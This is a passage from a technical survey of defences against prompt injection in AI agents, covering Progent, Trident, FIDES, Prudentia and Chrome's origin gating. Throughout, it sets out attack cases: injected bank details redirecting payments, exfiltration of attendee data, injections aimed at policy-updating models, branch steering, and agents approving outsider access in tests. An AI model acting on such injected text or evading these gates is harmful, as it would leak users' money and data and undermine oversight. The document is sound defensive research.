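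Only 6% of the policy updates widened the agent's permissions, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that reviewing such updates would be little trouble. The figure probably understates the burden in open-ended work, because the generic policy already allowed the harmless reading tools, so an agent could often read something new without a wider policy. The agent in the debugging example, by contrast, has to ask before it reads a new file.

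*Trident* reports far more interruptions for Progent on the same benchmark, between 1.06 and 1.62 approval requests per attacked run. This is hard to reconcile with only 6% of updates being widenings, because an AgentDojo task takes about 3.5 steps and Progent proposes at most one update per step, so most runs would have no widenings. The attacks and different models may explain part of the gap, and the *Trident* count might include approval of the first policy.

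### What the guarantee leaves to the approver

Monotonic confinement ensures that no widening happens silently, but it doesn't determine which widenings are legitimate. The solver will correctly report a widening whether the debugging agent's new policy adds the production log or the payroll database. The approver alone is responsible for telling these cases apart.

With automatic approval, the guarantee has no practical effect, because the allowed set can grow at any step regardless of the solver's result. The main AgentDojo and ASB results come from this setting, so they show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies even after reading injected text, not that the solver protects anyone. That finding is useful, but it covers only one model facing particular attacks.

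Automatic denial fully preserves the guarantee, but the agent can never gain permissions beyond those in the first policy. The debugging agent would never get its log unless the first policy already covered it. If the updating model removes a tool that the agent turns out to need, the agent loses it permanently, because restoring it would widen the policy and Progent would deny that. Longer tasks give the model more chances to make this mistake.

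Results from AgentDyn, a benchmark where every task requires replanning, fit this concern. Li and colleagues found that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 37.8% to 1.7%, but utility without attacks fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, utility fell from 51.7% to 25.0%. They attribute the loss to the large number of tools, which made it hard to assign permissions accurately. Errors accumulated over long tasks until Progent blocked nearly every useful tool.

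But these runs may not have used policy updates. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which tests defences on the same benchmark, notes that the released AgentDyn code for Progent leaves updates off by default. If Li and colleagues kept that default, they tested a fixed policy written from the request, and their result again shows why such policies fail on open-ended tasks. Their account of errors building up during a run suggests that updates were on, though. Either way, Progent did not grant the permissions these tasks needed.

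### When a narrowing can do harm

One way to avoid having to widen a policy is to start with a broad one and tighten it. An earlier version of the *Progent* paper gives the example of a banking agent that has to send money to Apple but doesn't know the account number. The first policy allows payments to any recipient. After the agent looks up the account with a tool called get_recipient, the policy narrows to that account. Nobody has to approve anything. This approach suits tasks where only an argument is missing at the start, such as the Slack invitation or the bill in an email.

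The broad policy leaves the agent exposed until it is narrowed, and the solver does not check whether the narrowing is correct. Suppose the agent gets the account number from an email and an attacker has altered that number. The updating model then proposes a policy that allows payments only to the attacker. The earlier policy already allowed those payments, so the change counts as a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. The agent can now pay the attacker but not Apple, even though monotonic confinement holds throughout. The banking example avoids this problem because Shi and colleagues assume that get_recipient is a trusted source and can return only an account number.

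### The objection from NVIDIA

Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for giving unrestricted text from the environment to the model that updates the policy. An attacker who knows the design can write text aimed at that model instead of the agent, or at both. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same objection and argues that the two-step update doesn't adequately address it, because the system still relies on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results.

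Shi and colleagues answer that even if injected text corrupts the proposed policy, the solver identifies any new permission as a widening, which Progent won't apply without approval. This is a good reply as long as the approver exercises some judgement, because even an attacker who completely controls the updating model can't obtain a new permission without the approver's consent. But the check gives no protection under automatic approval, and it doesn't catch a narrowing to the wrong value.

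Shi and colleagues also tested attacks designed for this weakness, with every widening of the policy approved. One attack included an instruction to allow all tools if the updating model was reading the text to update a policy. Another added a reminder to permit whatever the injected task required. They generated a third set with AgentVigil, an automated tool that searches for effective injections. Attack success rose only slightly. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) put the reported range at roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. They also found that an adaptive attack had little effect when they ran Progent with a much weaker model.

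For these attacks to work, the injected text has to get the updating model to add the permission and then get the agent to use it. Both steps are easier when the task itself tells the agent to follow the text. *Trident* reports that 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded on ReplanInject, its benchmark of such tasks, when all updates were approved. The objection by Xiang and colleagues is therefore strongest for the tasks that most need policy changes.

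### Who could judge the widenings instead

Xiang and colleagues propose that a model can still judge policy changes if it receives a structured record of the agent's actions and the exact difference between the old and new policies, rather than raw emails and web pages. It would decide only whether the user's task justifies the change. An attacker would have far less room to influence that decision.

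Progent could probably accommodate this, since its policies are structured and its solver already identifies which changes widen access. The judge could reasonably accept read access to one service's log for a debugging task and refuse access to payroll. A new payee would be harder to judge, because without the surrounding text an attacker's account number looks like anyone else's. Xiang and colleagues accept that some cases are too ambiguous for any model and need a person.

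NVIDIA's OpenShell also bases the decision on the proposed rule, but a person makes it. OpenShell runs agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access. When it blocks a request, it can tell the agent which host, program, method and path were involved, according to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*. The agent then drafts a narrow rule, such as permission for one program to update files in one folder of a code repository, and waits for a developer outside the sandbox to approve or reject it. A developer who rejects the rule can give a reason so that the agent drafts a narrower one. NVIDIA advises developers to judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation only as supporting context. The feature is off by default.

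Progent's approver module also accepts fixed rules for particular tools. A user could automatically approve wider permissions for tools that read only trusted local data, and review the rest. Such rules need care because local data, such as the production log, can contain text from outsiders. Shi and colleagues did not include this option in their comparison of approver settings.

The earlier version of the paper describes a more specific rule, which a developer writes before any task begins. If get_recipient can return only trusted recipients, the developer can specify that every recipient it returns is added to the list of permitted payees. The policy then widens during the task without a person approving the change or a model deciding, based on an email, who should be paid. The developer must have foreseen that the list would be missing some payees, but doesn't need to know who they will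 be.

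## How Trident completes prewritten rules with data found later

The rule for get_recipient fixes in advance where a new payee may come from, but not who it will be. *Trident* (November 2026) describes a whole agent built around rules of this kind. People and a model write the rules beforehand with a blank in them, such as the account to pay, and ordinary software later fills the blank from a source the rule names. Permissions therefore change during the task, but no model writes a rule in response to untrusted content.

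In the paper's main example, Jane, the user's manager, forwards a caterer's email about last week's team offsite. It contains an invoice and a few other requests. The user asks the agent to handle the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. The user's request specifies who sent the email and which account to use, but not the payee, the amount or the other actions.

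An attacker has added two lines to the email. The first is a notice that the caterer's bank details have changed, with an account number beginning LT12. The second is a request to send the attendee list, including everyone's dietary and accessibility needs, to an outside address. An agent that reads the email directly could easily follow both, because they look like the caterer's other requests.

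### Three models and a monitor

Trident divides the agent's work among three language models. One of them, the planner, chooses the tool calls. It receives the user's request and the tool definitions but never the text of the email. When a tool returns untrusted text, the planner receives a handle, a short name such as h1 that stands for the stored text. The planner can pass a handle to a tool, for example as the body of a message, without receiving the text itself.

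The data reader reads the text and answers the planner's questions about it. It has no tools and starts afresh for each question. Each answer must fit a form that the planner or administrator fixed beforehand. The planner may see the answer to any field with a finite list of possible answers, such as yes or no. Open-ended fields, such as an amount of money or a drafted reply, come back as further handles.

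The policy writer writes the task's rules from the user's request, the company's standing policy and the tool definitions. It finishes before the agent opens the email. After that, it receives no tool results, no proposals from the planner and no notice of blocked calls, so an attacker who has influenced the planner can't influence the rules through it. This avoids the weakness that Xiang and colleagues criticise in Progent, where the model that updates the rules reads raw tool results.

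The fourth component, the reference monitor, is ordinary software. It stores the texts behind the handles, fills the blanks in the rules, and checks every model's output before it takes effect. Trident's guarantees concern only the monitor and hold however badly the models behave.

### The caterer's invoice, step by step

Before anyone uses the agent, an administrator writes a root policy by hand. It sets the outer limit on the agent's permissions, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. In the example, the root policy lets the agent exchange email with colleagues and with vendor contacts on file, and pay up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file: Panera (the caterer), Starbucks and Dunkin Donuts.

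A policy that covers every office task is too broad for this one, so the policy writer narrows it. It writes a task ceiling that allows one payment, plus email to Jane and to one vendor contact. It also writes an initial policy that lets the agent read Jane's email and reply to her straight away. The initial policy has no payment rule because nobody knows the payee yet.

The payment rule comes from a policy template, a rule with a parameter that the monitor fills in during the task. The administrator keeps a library of templates in the root policy, and the policy writer selects the ones that the task might need. The payment template allows one payment of at most $5,000 to account θ if θ comes from a vendor record on file. A second template allows one email to the contact on the same record. The policy writer can tighten a template, for instance by lowering the cap if the user has mentioned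 a maximum of $2,500, but it can't loosen a template or write a new one.

The monitor then uses the Z3 solver, as Progent does, to check that the ceiling allows everything in the initial policy and that the root policy allows everything in the ceiling. It also checks that the ceiling allows every permitted way of filling each blank, which here means a payment to any of the three vendors. Trident's rules can depend on earlier calls as well as the current one, so they can limit the order and number of calls. The monitor must then compare the sequences of calls that the policies allow, not just individual calls.

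When the task starts, the agent opens the email and the planner gets a handle. The planner sends the data reader an invoice form with four fields: whether the email contains an invoice, which vendor on file sent it, the amount, and a draft reply. The planner sees the first two answers, "yes" and "Panera", while the amount and the reply stay sealed.

Next, the planner looks up Panera in the vendor records, which the company treats as trusted. The monitor copies Panera's account number into the payment template, and the agent may now make one payment to that account. The planner proposes the payment, with the sealed amount as an argument. The monitor confirms that the amount is under the cap and lets the call run, which uses up the rule.

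Filling in the blank widens the agent's permissions, because the agent can now make a payment that the policy previously blocked. Nobody has to approve it at that point, because the administrator and the policy writer accepted the full range of possible payments before any model read the email.

### Why the injected account fails

Suppose the injected line causes the data reader to extract the LT12 account as the payee. The account number comes back as an untrusted handle, and the planner may propose a payment to it. The template accepts only an account from a vendor record. The monitor tracks the tool, record and field that supplied each value, so even a trusted value from another tool would be rejected. The payment also violates the root policy, so the monitor refuses it without giving the user a chance to approve it by mistake. The attendee list fails in the same way, because the outside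 address belongs to neither a colleague nor a vendor contact on file.

The attacker can still influence the payment. A false answer on the form could send it to Starbucks instead of Panera, and the attacker could raise the invoice amount to just under $5,000. No trusted record states what the company owes, so the template can only cap the amount. Still, the money would go to a vendor the company knows and could presumably be recovered, which is a much smaller loss than a transfer to a stranger. The template also relies on the vendor records, so an attacker who can add a false supplier to them can get it paid.

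*ToolFence* also ties arguments to sources, but by different rules. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, ToolFence accepts the account in that bill because the user chose the file. It would block an account from any other source, but not one that an attacker had written into the bill itself. When the agent needs a permission that the initial rules left out, a separate model reviews the proposed action and can grant the permission. This suits needs that no template covers, but untrusted text may have shaped the proposal under review. That risk did not materialise in tests on AgentDojo with Alibaba's Qwen3-max, where ToolFence cut attack success from 21.2% to zero and reduced utility by two percentage points.

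### When no rule covers a call

Trident sends a call to the user if the root policy allows it but the task's own rules don't. Suppose the caterer also asks for a small damage fee. The root policy would allow a second payment to Panera's account, but the ceiling allows only one. The monitor shows the user the exact call with all its arguments and marks those that came from untrusted text. If the user approves, the call runs once, and repeating it would need a new approval. The planner learns only whether the call ran.

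A user who expects several such payments can instead request an amendment, a new rule that lasts until the task ends. The policy writer drafts it from the user's words, the monitor checks the draft against the root policy, and the user confirms the checked version. An amendment can exceed the task ceiling but not the root policy.

If all the inputs to a call are trusted, the monitor grants a one-time approval on the user's behalf without showing the user anything. This saves interruptions, but it also means that such a call can exceed the task ceiling without the user seeing it. A planner could make such a call by mistake. In principle, an attacker could also cause one, because the labels on the arguments do not record why the planner chose the call. For example, a false "yes" from the data reader might lead the planner to delete a file that belongs to the user.

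Of the 90 attacker goals in the *Trident* benchmark, 16, such as deleting one of the user's files, needed no value from the attacker. Attacks with these goals succeeded in 0.9% of runs when the researchers granted every request. Each success depended on a request that the user would have seen, so automatic approval let none of them through. An administrator would still be wise to use the root policy to forbid any action that should never happen without the user seeing it.

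### Counting what the planner learns

The planner must learn something from the email to do the task. A traditional approach marks every decision that depends on untrusted data as untrusted. This works in an ordinary program, where the effect of a branch eventually ends. But an agent that replans chooses each step based on everything it has learned, so after one untrusted answer, all its later decisions would be untrusted and the monitor would have to block them. Trident instead measures how much untrusted data influences the planner's decisions and limits the total.

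An answer with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits of information, and the monitor charges that amount to an influence budget, β. For the invoice form, the yes-or-no field costs one bit and the choice between three vendors costs log₂ 3:

1 + log₂ 3 ≈ 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits.

The amount and the draft reply add nothing to the charge, because the planner never sees them. The charge does not depend on the answers.

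An attacker could also convey information by making queries or tool calls fail. The monitor therefore deducts one bit from a second budget, the feedback budget σ, whenever the success or failure of a query or tool call might depend on hidden data. If a deduction would exceed what is left in either budget, the monitor withholds the answer or does not run the step.

Sending the invoice form and then proposing the payment uses 2.58 bits of influence and two bits of feedback. The two steps have ten possible outcomes. In one, the form fails. In three, it returns no invoice and one of the three vendors. In the other six, it returns an invoice from one of the three vendors, and the payment then either runs or doesn't.

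### Two theorems

The first theorem, authority confinement, limits what the agent can ever be allowed to do. As before, A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, here regardless of their order. Let Enabled(Pₜ) be the calls that the task's rules allow at step t, and let Eₜ be all the calls that the rules written so far could come to allow, including templates whose blanks are still empty. Then at every step

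Enabled(Pₜ) ⊆ Eₜ ⊆ A(P_root),

and when the task begins

E₀ ⊆ A(P_ceil) ⊆ A(P_root).

Filling in a template makes available a call that was already in Eₜ. Only a user-confirmed amendment can enlarge Eₜ, and one-time approvals leave it unchanged. Every call that runs, including an approved one, must pass the root policy. Unlike Progent's monotonic confinement, this guarantee still limits the agent if the user approves everything.

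The second theorem, bounded influence, limits how far an attacker can steer the agent within those permissions. Fix the user's request, the root policy, the user's decisions and the models' random choices, and let the attacker's text vary in every possible way. Then

number of observable traces ≤ ⌊2^(β+σ)⌋.

An observable trace is the record of what the planner proposed, which calls ran and what replies came back, without the contents of the handles. The proof treats the possible runs as a branching tree. Each reply counted against the budgets is a branching point, and a point with d possible replies uses at least log₂ d bits, so a total of β + σ bits allows at most 2^(β+σ) endings. In the invoice example, with three bits of influence and two of feedback, the bound is 2⁵ = 32, and the actual number is ten. With both budgets at zero, the attacker's text cannot change the agent's plan.

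*Trident* uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove both theorems for a formal model of the monitor. A separate tool verified only selected routines of the Python program. The proofs assume that each of the agent's tools correctly declares what data it reads and changes, and that attackers cannot tamper with the screen where the user approves calls.

The second bound is loose in practice. The median run on the paper's benchmark used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. The low ends add up to 24 bits, or about 17 million possible traces, and the high ends add up to 36 bits, or about 69 billion. A limit that large is weak evidence that the attacker's options are harmless.

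The number of bits also doesn't reflect the danger. In one recorded task, the user asked the agent to compare two suppliers' offers and pay the cheapest supplier that could deliver on time, using that supplier's usual account. The planner used one bit per supplier to learn whether it could meet the deadline, and 2.8 bits to learn which past transaction showed the right account. It used another six bits to learn how many records were in the bank's reply to the payment, which mattered very little.

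An attacker may need to control only a single bit if the policy allows something harmful on one side of a choice. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their fake cookie notices are an example. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports 74 such attacks on agents that operate a computer screen. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against one that used Foerster and colleagues' design, so keeping the planner away from untrusted text gave almost no protection. Nobody has run these attacks on Trident, but *Trident* states that the system is open to branch steering in principle. In that case, the policy protects the user by limiting which actions are available on each branch.

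The budgets did not affect Trident's test results, because the researchers set them too high to be reached. They later replayed the recorded runs with each budget capped at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, completion under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and attack success when every request was granted fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, completion fell by 8 to 15 points, and attack success fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%. These figures are estimates, because a planner that could see its budget running low might have asked fewer questions.

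### FIDES, the nearest earlier design

Trident draws heavily on FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. FIDES also hides untrusted text from the planner by storing it in variables, and uses a separate model without tools to answer questions about it. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

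Before a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, the FIDES policy engine checks that the planner chose it in a trusted context. The planner can open a variable and read its text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the engine blocks consequential calls from then on. If the task is to create a calendar event when an email requests a meeting, the planner can ask for just a yes or no. Under the strict policy, even that answer would cause the engine to block the event. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser policy that accepts the answer, reasoning that one bit is too little to carry an injected instruction. But FIDES keeps no running total of these answers, and twenty of them can distinguish about a million cases.

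On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack its policies covered. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. It still has difficulty mostly with tasks where the content determines the plan, because the planner has to read the content and is then no longer allowed to act on it.

A person can let these tasks continue by approving the blocked calls. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a system that aims to reduce the number of approvals needed. It extends FIDES by letting the user endorse a piece of text instead of approving each call. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten, rather than answer ten requests. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. Endorsing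 a text requires more of the user than approving a call, though, because the user vouches for the whole text, including any line they skimmed past, and doesn't see the calls that follow from it.

FIDES is the only one of these designs that a large vendor has shipped. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, with an option to turn blocked calls into approval requests. Any tool a developer forgets to label counts as trusted, which is a risky default. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experimental feature for selected tools in GitHub's command-line coding agent.

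### A benchmark in which the content sets the plan

In few AgentDojo tasks, the next step depends on untrusted content, so *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel that reuses AgentDojo's tools with new data. In 43 of the tasks, part of the plan depends on the content. In 22 of these, the request names the action, but a condition or choice depends on the content, such as whether a venue has confirmed a booking. In another 18, the content determines which actions to take and how many, as with the caterer's email. The requests in the other three amount to "do what this email says".

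Each task has two attacker goals. The researchers wrote the injection for each goal in four styles, including a continuation in the email author's voice and a fake error message that presents the attack as the fix. They always placed the injection in content the agent must read. One pass through the benchmark produces 360 attacked runs, and they ran three passes for each model.

Attack success was measured under two assumptions about the user. The first is that the user grants every approval request, which is the worst a user could do. The second is that the user is attentive and rejects any request that shows the attacker's call, for example by naming the attacker's account. Real users fall somewhere in between. With GPT-4.1, the results for attacked runs were as follows.

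| System | Tasks completed | Attack success, every request granted | Attack success, attentive user | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 68.1% | No requests | None |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0.0% | No requests | None |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 0.1% | No requests | None |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 1.19 |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 11.9% | 2.09 |
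| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.91 |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were safe here but completed very few tasks. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, its policy refused a call that carried nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data. Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL's utility dropped severely on AgentDyn. Progent completed more tasks, but a third of attacks succeeded when the researchers approved every update. Even an attentive user missed some attacks, because no request showed the attacker's call.

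The ranking changed with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. FIDES with approvals completed 75.2% of attacked runs and Trident completed 64.4%. FIDES's lead came from the 18 tasks where the content determines the actions, and on those tasks it asked the user about twice per run. Its planner had also read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of runs, which left the user's review as the only check. If the user would tolerate at most one approval per run, Trident completed slightly more runs than FIDES, 57.3% against 54.7%.

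In the test with two suppliers' offers, a planted note gave a different payment account for one supplier. The agent paid the attacker in all three runs without a defense and in two runs with Progent, both times after a policy update. With Trident, it paid the right supplier in all three runs, and two of those runs each needed one approval request.

### How much depends on the user

Across the four models, Trident made between 0.91 and 1.25 approval requests per attacked run on ReplanInject, and about one for every two runs on AgentDojo. It therefore reduces approvals but does not eliminate them. With an attentive user, no ReplanInject attack succeeded with any model. On AgentDojo, one attack in 909 succeeded with gpt-oss-120b, because the root policy let every Slack task visit web pages.

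Users may find it hard to stay attentive. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of Trident's requests on ReplanInject showed an attacker's call, and most of the rest were for steps the task needed. A user who sees ten or more reasonable requests for every bad one will probably learn to click "approve". *Trident* calculates that if users wrongly approved one bad request in ten, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. That error rate seems optimistic for a tired user, but even with every request granted, at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded.

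Attack success stays low because the planner rarely proposes the attacker's call, and in 93.3% of attacked ReplanInject runs it never did. Injections averaged 428 characters, and the models driving Progent and the undefended agent typically received at least 376 of those characters. Trident's planner never received a piece longer than 46 characters, and all but the shortest pieces also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planner's own proposals.

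The researchers also tested attacks designed for Trident, using GPT-4.1 and granting every request. The most effective attack, which presented the attacker's account as a correction to the payment the user had asked for, succeeded 10.0% of the time. Another was meant to overwhelm the user with approval requests but barely changed their number. An attentive user would have caught all of these attacks.

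Trident also worked in a small test with several agents, in which a coordinator delegated to specialist agents that shared one monitor, one root policy and one pair of budgets. Without a defence, the specialists' reports carried injected text to the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs. With Trident, the test for injected text flagged one report, but it contained only booking dates that the user had supplied.

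The same team designed Trident and the benchmark used to evaluate it, so the benchmark may suit Trident's strengths. The team also chose to test older models, because newer ones resist the standard injections and would leave little for a defence to prevent. The results therefore measure how much Trident helps protect models that attackers can fool, and a current frontier model would probably benefit less.

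### Where Trident struggles

Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs on the 18 tasks where the right actions depend on the content, which are the tasks that most need permissions to change. Security rules seldom caused failures directly. The researchers read 48 failed runs from across the benchmark and found that in 27 the planner had picked the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the data reader answered wrongly or the planner stopped too soon. Only one failed because it needed text that Trident keeps sealed. Better models could therefore improve the results considerably, although planning through forms and handles is presumably harder than planning from the text.

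When a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, no policy can always tell the user's intent from an attacker's, so better models won't help. On the three tasks of this kind, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the researchers granted every request. In these cases, Trident relies on the root policy to rule out the worst actions and on the user to judge the rest.

Trident is also expensive. A ReplanInject run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 for an undefended agent. With GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much as Progent, and a run took 34 seconds on average.

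Someone has to write the root policies for each domain, and these may contain gaps. To see how much the policies mattered, the researchers replaced them with generic ones that allowed all reading and required a task rule or an approval for every change. With GPT-4.1, completion under attack fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, and attack success with every request granted rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. Requests rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run. These results are encouraging for anyone who lacks the time to write a detailed policy, but they come from a single pass. Generic policies also remove much of the outer limit on what the agent may do, so a careless approval could do far more damage.

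ReplanInject has no programming tasks, and the debugging agent would be a harder case for Trident than an invoice task. An administrator could write a template that lets the agent read one log, whose path comes from the company's records of its services. But logs contain text from outsiders, so the planner would get only a handle to the log and have to ask questions about its contents. Finding out which of 200 source files the error came from would use log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits, because "none of them" is also a possible answer. Understanding why the code failed may require the error message itself, which Trident would not show to the planner unless the administrator had declared the log trusted.

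## How Chrome adds websites to the permitted set during a task

Trident keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. That is hard for an agent that browses the web, because it often has to read a page to know what to click. In Google Chrome, the planning model reads web pages directly. A separate check limits which websites the agent may use, and the list of permitted websites can grow during the task.

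*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) set out this design for Chrome's security team. The agent runs on Google's Gemini model and works in the user's browser, where the user may be signed in to email, a bank and many other accounts. Google calls the feature auto browse.

### Why the agent can't list its websites in advance

Browsers separate websites by origin. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an origin as the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), hostname and port number. Pages at example.com and www.example.com have different origins, even if one company runs both. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one origin can't read a page from another, so a malicious page in one tab can't read a bank statement open in another.

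An agent can carry data across this boundary by reading one site and typing what it learned into another. Wang and colleagues tested five agentic browsers, not including Chrome. Each agent handled private data on one site, then visited a page with an injected instruction to post that data. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in about two-thirds of runs.

A fixed list of origins would limit such leaks, but users rarely name every site a task needs. For example, a user might write, "Find a good lasagne recipe and fill a basket with the ingredients at a shop that delivers tonight." The agent has to search for a recipe and find out which shops deliver, and the shop it picks may use a separate origin for sign-in or payment.

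### From the recipe to the shop

Parker's design, called Agent Origin Sets, has two lists of origins. The agent may read pages from read-only origins, and may also click and type on pages from read-writable ones. A gating function that receives no untrusted web content must approve each addition to either list. Parker doesn't specify the function's exact inputs, but they presumably include the user's request and the proposed origin.

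In the lasagne task, the planner might first propose a recipe site, recipes.example. The gate classifies the site as relevant to the request and adds it to the read-only list. Chrome then shows the planner the page, but leaves out any iframe (a frame that embeds another page, often an advertisement) whose origin isn't on the list. Readers' comments are usually part of the recipe page itself, so the planner reads those too.

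One comment recommends a shop, grocer.example, and the planner proposes to go there. The gate has not read the comment or the recipe. It decides that a task about buying ingredients calls for this shop and adds it to the read-writable list so that the agent can fill a basket. This widens the agent's permissions without a person approving the change.

In another comment, an attacker tells the agent to open the user's webmail and paste the latest message below the recipe. The planner may try to follow this instruction, but it can't add the webmail site by itself, and the gate should refuse to add it because the user's request has nothing to do with email. The agent also can't post the message, because it has read-only access to the recipe site.

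An attacker could instead have the agent open a web address that contains private data, and the attacker's server would record that data. Ordinary code therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. If the shop's page sends the browser to a new origin, such as a separate checkout site, a model must vet that origin too.

The lists don't track which data goes where. The agent may take anything it has read to any writable origin. If it can read R origins and write to W of them, there are

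W × (R − 1)

routes by which data can cross from one origin to another. With the recipe site, the shop and a webmail tab that the user has chosen to share, there are 1 × 2 = 2 routes. Adding a second shop raises this to 2 × 3 = 6, including one from the user's mail to the new shop. Chrome tracks the lists for each session, and Parker doesn't describe any way to remove an origin once the agent has finished with it.

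Wang and colleagues propose a stricter design, SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin and prompts the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. It eliminated the leaks in their tests. But it would probably interrupt the lasagne task when the agent first typed an ingredient into the shop's search box, whereas Chrome's lists allow this without a prompt.

### The Critic and the user's confirmations

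An action on a permitted shopping site can still be unsafe, so Chrome uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, to review each action the planner proposes and veto any that don't serve the user's goal. The critic's input is also restricted, to metadata about the action. It might approve adding pasta to the basket but reject changing the account's email address on the same site. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan, and it can return control to the user after repeated failures. Parker names CaMeL as a partial inspiration for the critic.

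The gate uses a variant of the Critic to decide whether the agent may navigate to a new origin. But the gate's decision opens the whole origin for later use, while the Critic's covers only one action.

Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or let the user finish. It may fail to pause, because Chrome must first recognise the action as consequential. In the lasagne task, the agent should fill the basket and leave payment to the user.

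These checks have to cover more than the choice of site, as an experiment with other browser agents shows. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to complete the setup tasks listed in a guide. An attacker's note in the guide told them to register a webhook, an address to which the service would automatically send the account's billing events. In a second scenario, the agents only had to summarise a page, but a note led them to approve an outsider's access to the account. The agents did what the attacker wanted in all 73 attack runs across the two scenarios.

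A gate like Chrome's might stop the second attack by refusing the approval page, which has its own origin and isn't needed for a summary. It would have good reason to admit the settings page in the first attack, because the user asked for setup work. The Critic could then see an unfamiliar webhook address, but the user never said which address was right. Hossen proposes that the service compare the request with what the user's task explicitly named. This check stopped the action in all 70 attack runs where Hossen tried it.

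### What Google has released

Google announced much of this design before building all of it. Parker states that the first version of origin gating tracked only the read-writable set. This may mean either that the agent could read any site or that every site it read also became writable. In the second case, the attacker's comment about webmail would be more dangerous, because the agent could post on the recipe site.

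Google released auto browse to the public on 28 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini* (2026). The preview was available to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. According to Google's launch announcement, *The new era of browsing*, auto browse pauses for purchases and social media posts.

According to the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser can ask either a Google server or the user to approve a new origin. It can also run in a "dark launch" mode, which logs the server's answer without acting on it. By default, Chromium turns on prompts for sensitive sites but turns off confirmation of other new origins. Another default lets the agent's tool requests add new origins implicitly, though the code comments don't explain what checks come first. Google can override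 these defaults in the browsers it ships, so users may have different settings.

Google's help page *Gemini in Chrome* lists settings that let a company's administrator allow or block web addresses for auto browse. These settings could serve as an outer limit on what the gate can allow. As of May 2026, according to the page, auto browse was not yet available to users with company-managed accounts.

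By August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) was describing employees' use of auto browse in Chrome Enterprise, the business version of Chrome. This version includes the Critic, limits the agent to relevant origins, and requires a person's approval for actions such as finalising a contract or sending a mass email. The company's rules on access and sharing sensitive data also apply to the agent. Berschadski doesn't mention separate lists for reading and writing, so it is unclear whether Google has finished the original design.

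### Missing measurements

Google has not published attack success rates for auto browse, or figures for how often the gate admits a harmful site or refuses a useful one. Parker describes automated attacks that Google runs against the agent to guide engineering, but gives no results. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a serious breach.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) ran the closest independent test, examining seven browsers in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. On one test page, they wrote that Alice liked cats, and in an embedded frame from another origin, they wrote that she liked horses. When they asked which animals Alice liked, Gemini in Chrome used the text in the frame. They conclude that an attacker could use the agent to steal data across origins if an injection succeeded.

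This test doesn't show that the gate failed, because the frame helped answer the user's question and even a complete version of Agent Origin Sets might have admitted it. Auto browse also refused to follow a simple instruction on another test page, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute the refusal to the model's training and warn that a more sophisticated injection might work. They note that Google hasn't explained how the gate determines relevance or how well it resists malicious input.

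Hiding frames also removes only some of the text that outsiders write. Many sites run third-party scripts that add content directly to the page, and browsers normally treat that content as the site's own. In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) examined 1,270 real web pages and found that standard browser attribution assigned 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. A filter based on frames would let those elements through.

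### How much should the gate see?

The argument for using a model as the gate is that ordinary code can easily block a site that isn't on a list, but can't easily decide whether the site belongs there. Xiang and colleagues make this argument with the agent whose billing service has retired its old address. Code can detect that the agent wants to use a new address, but approving the change requires judging whether the address serves the same task or introduces a risky new source of data. That judgment depends on context too varied to write down as rules.

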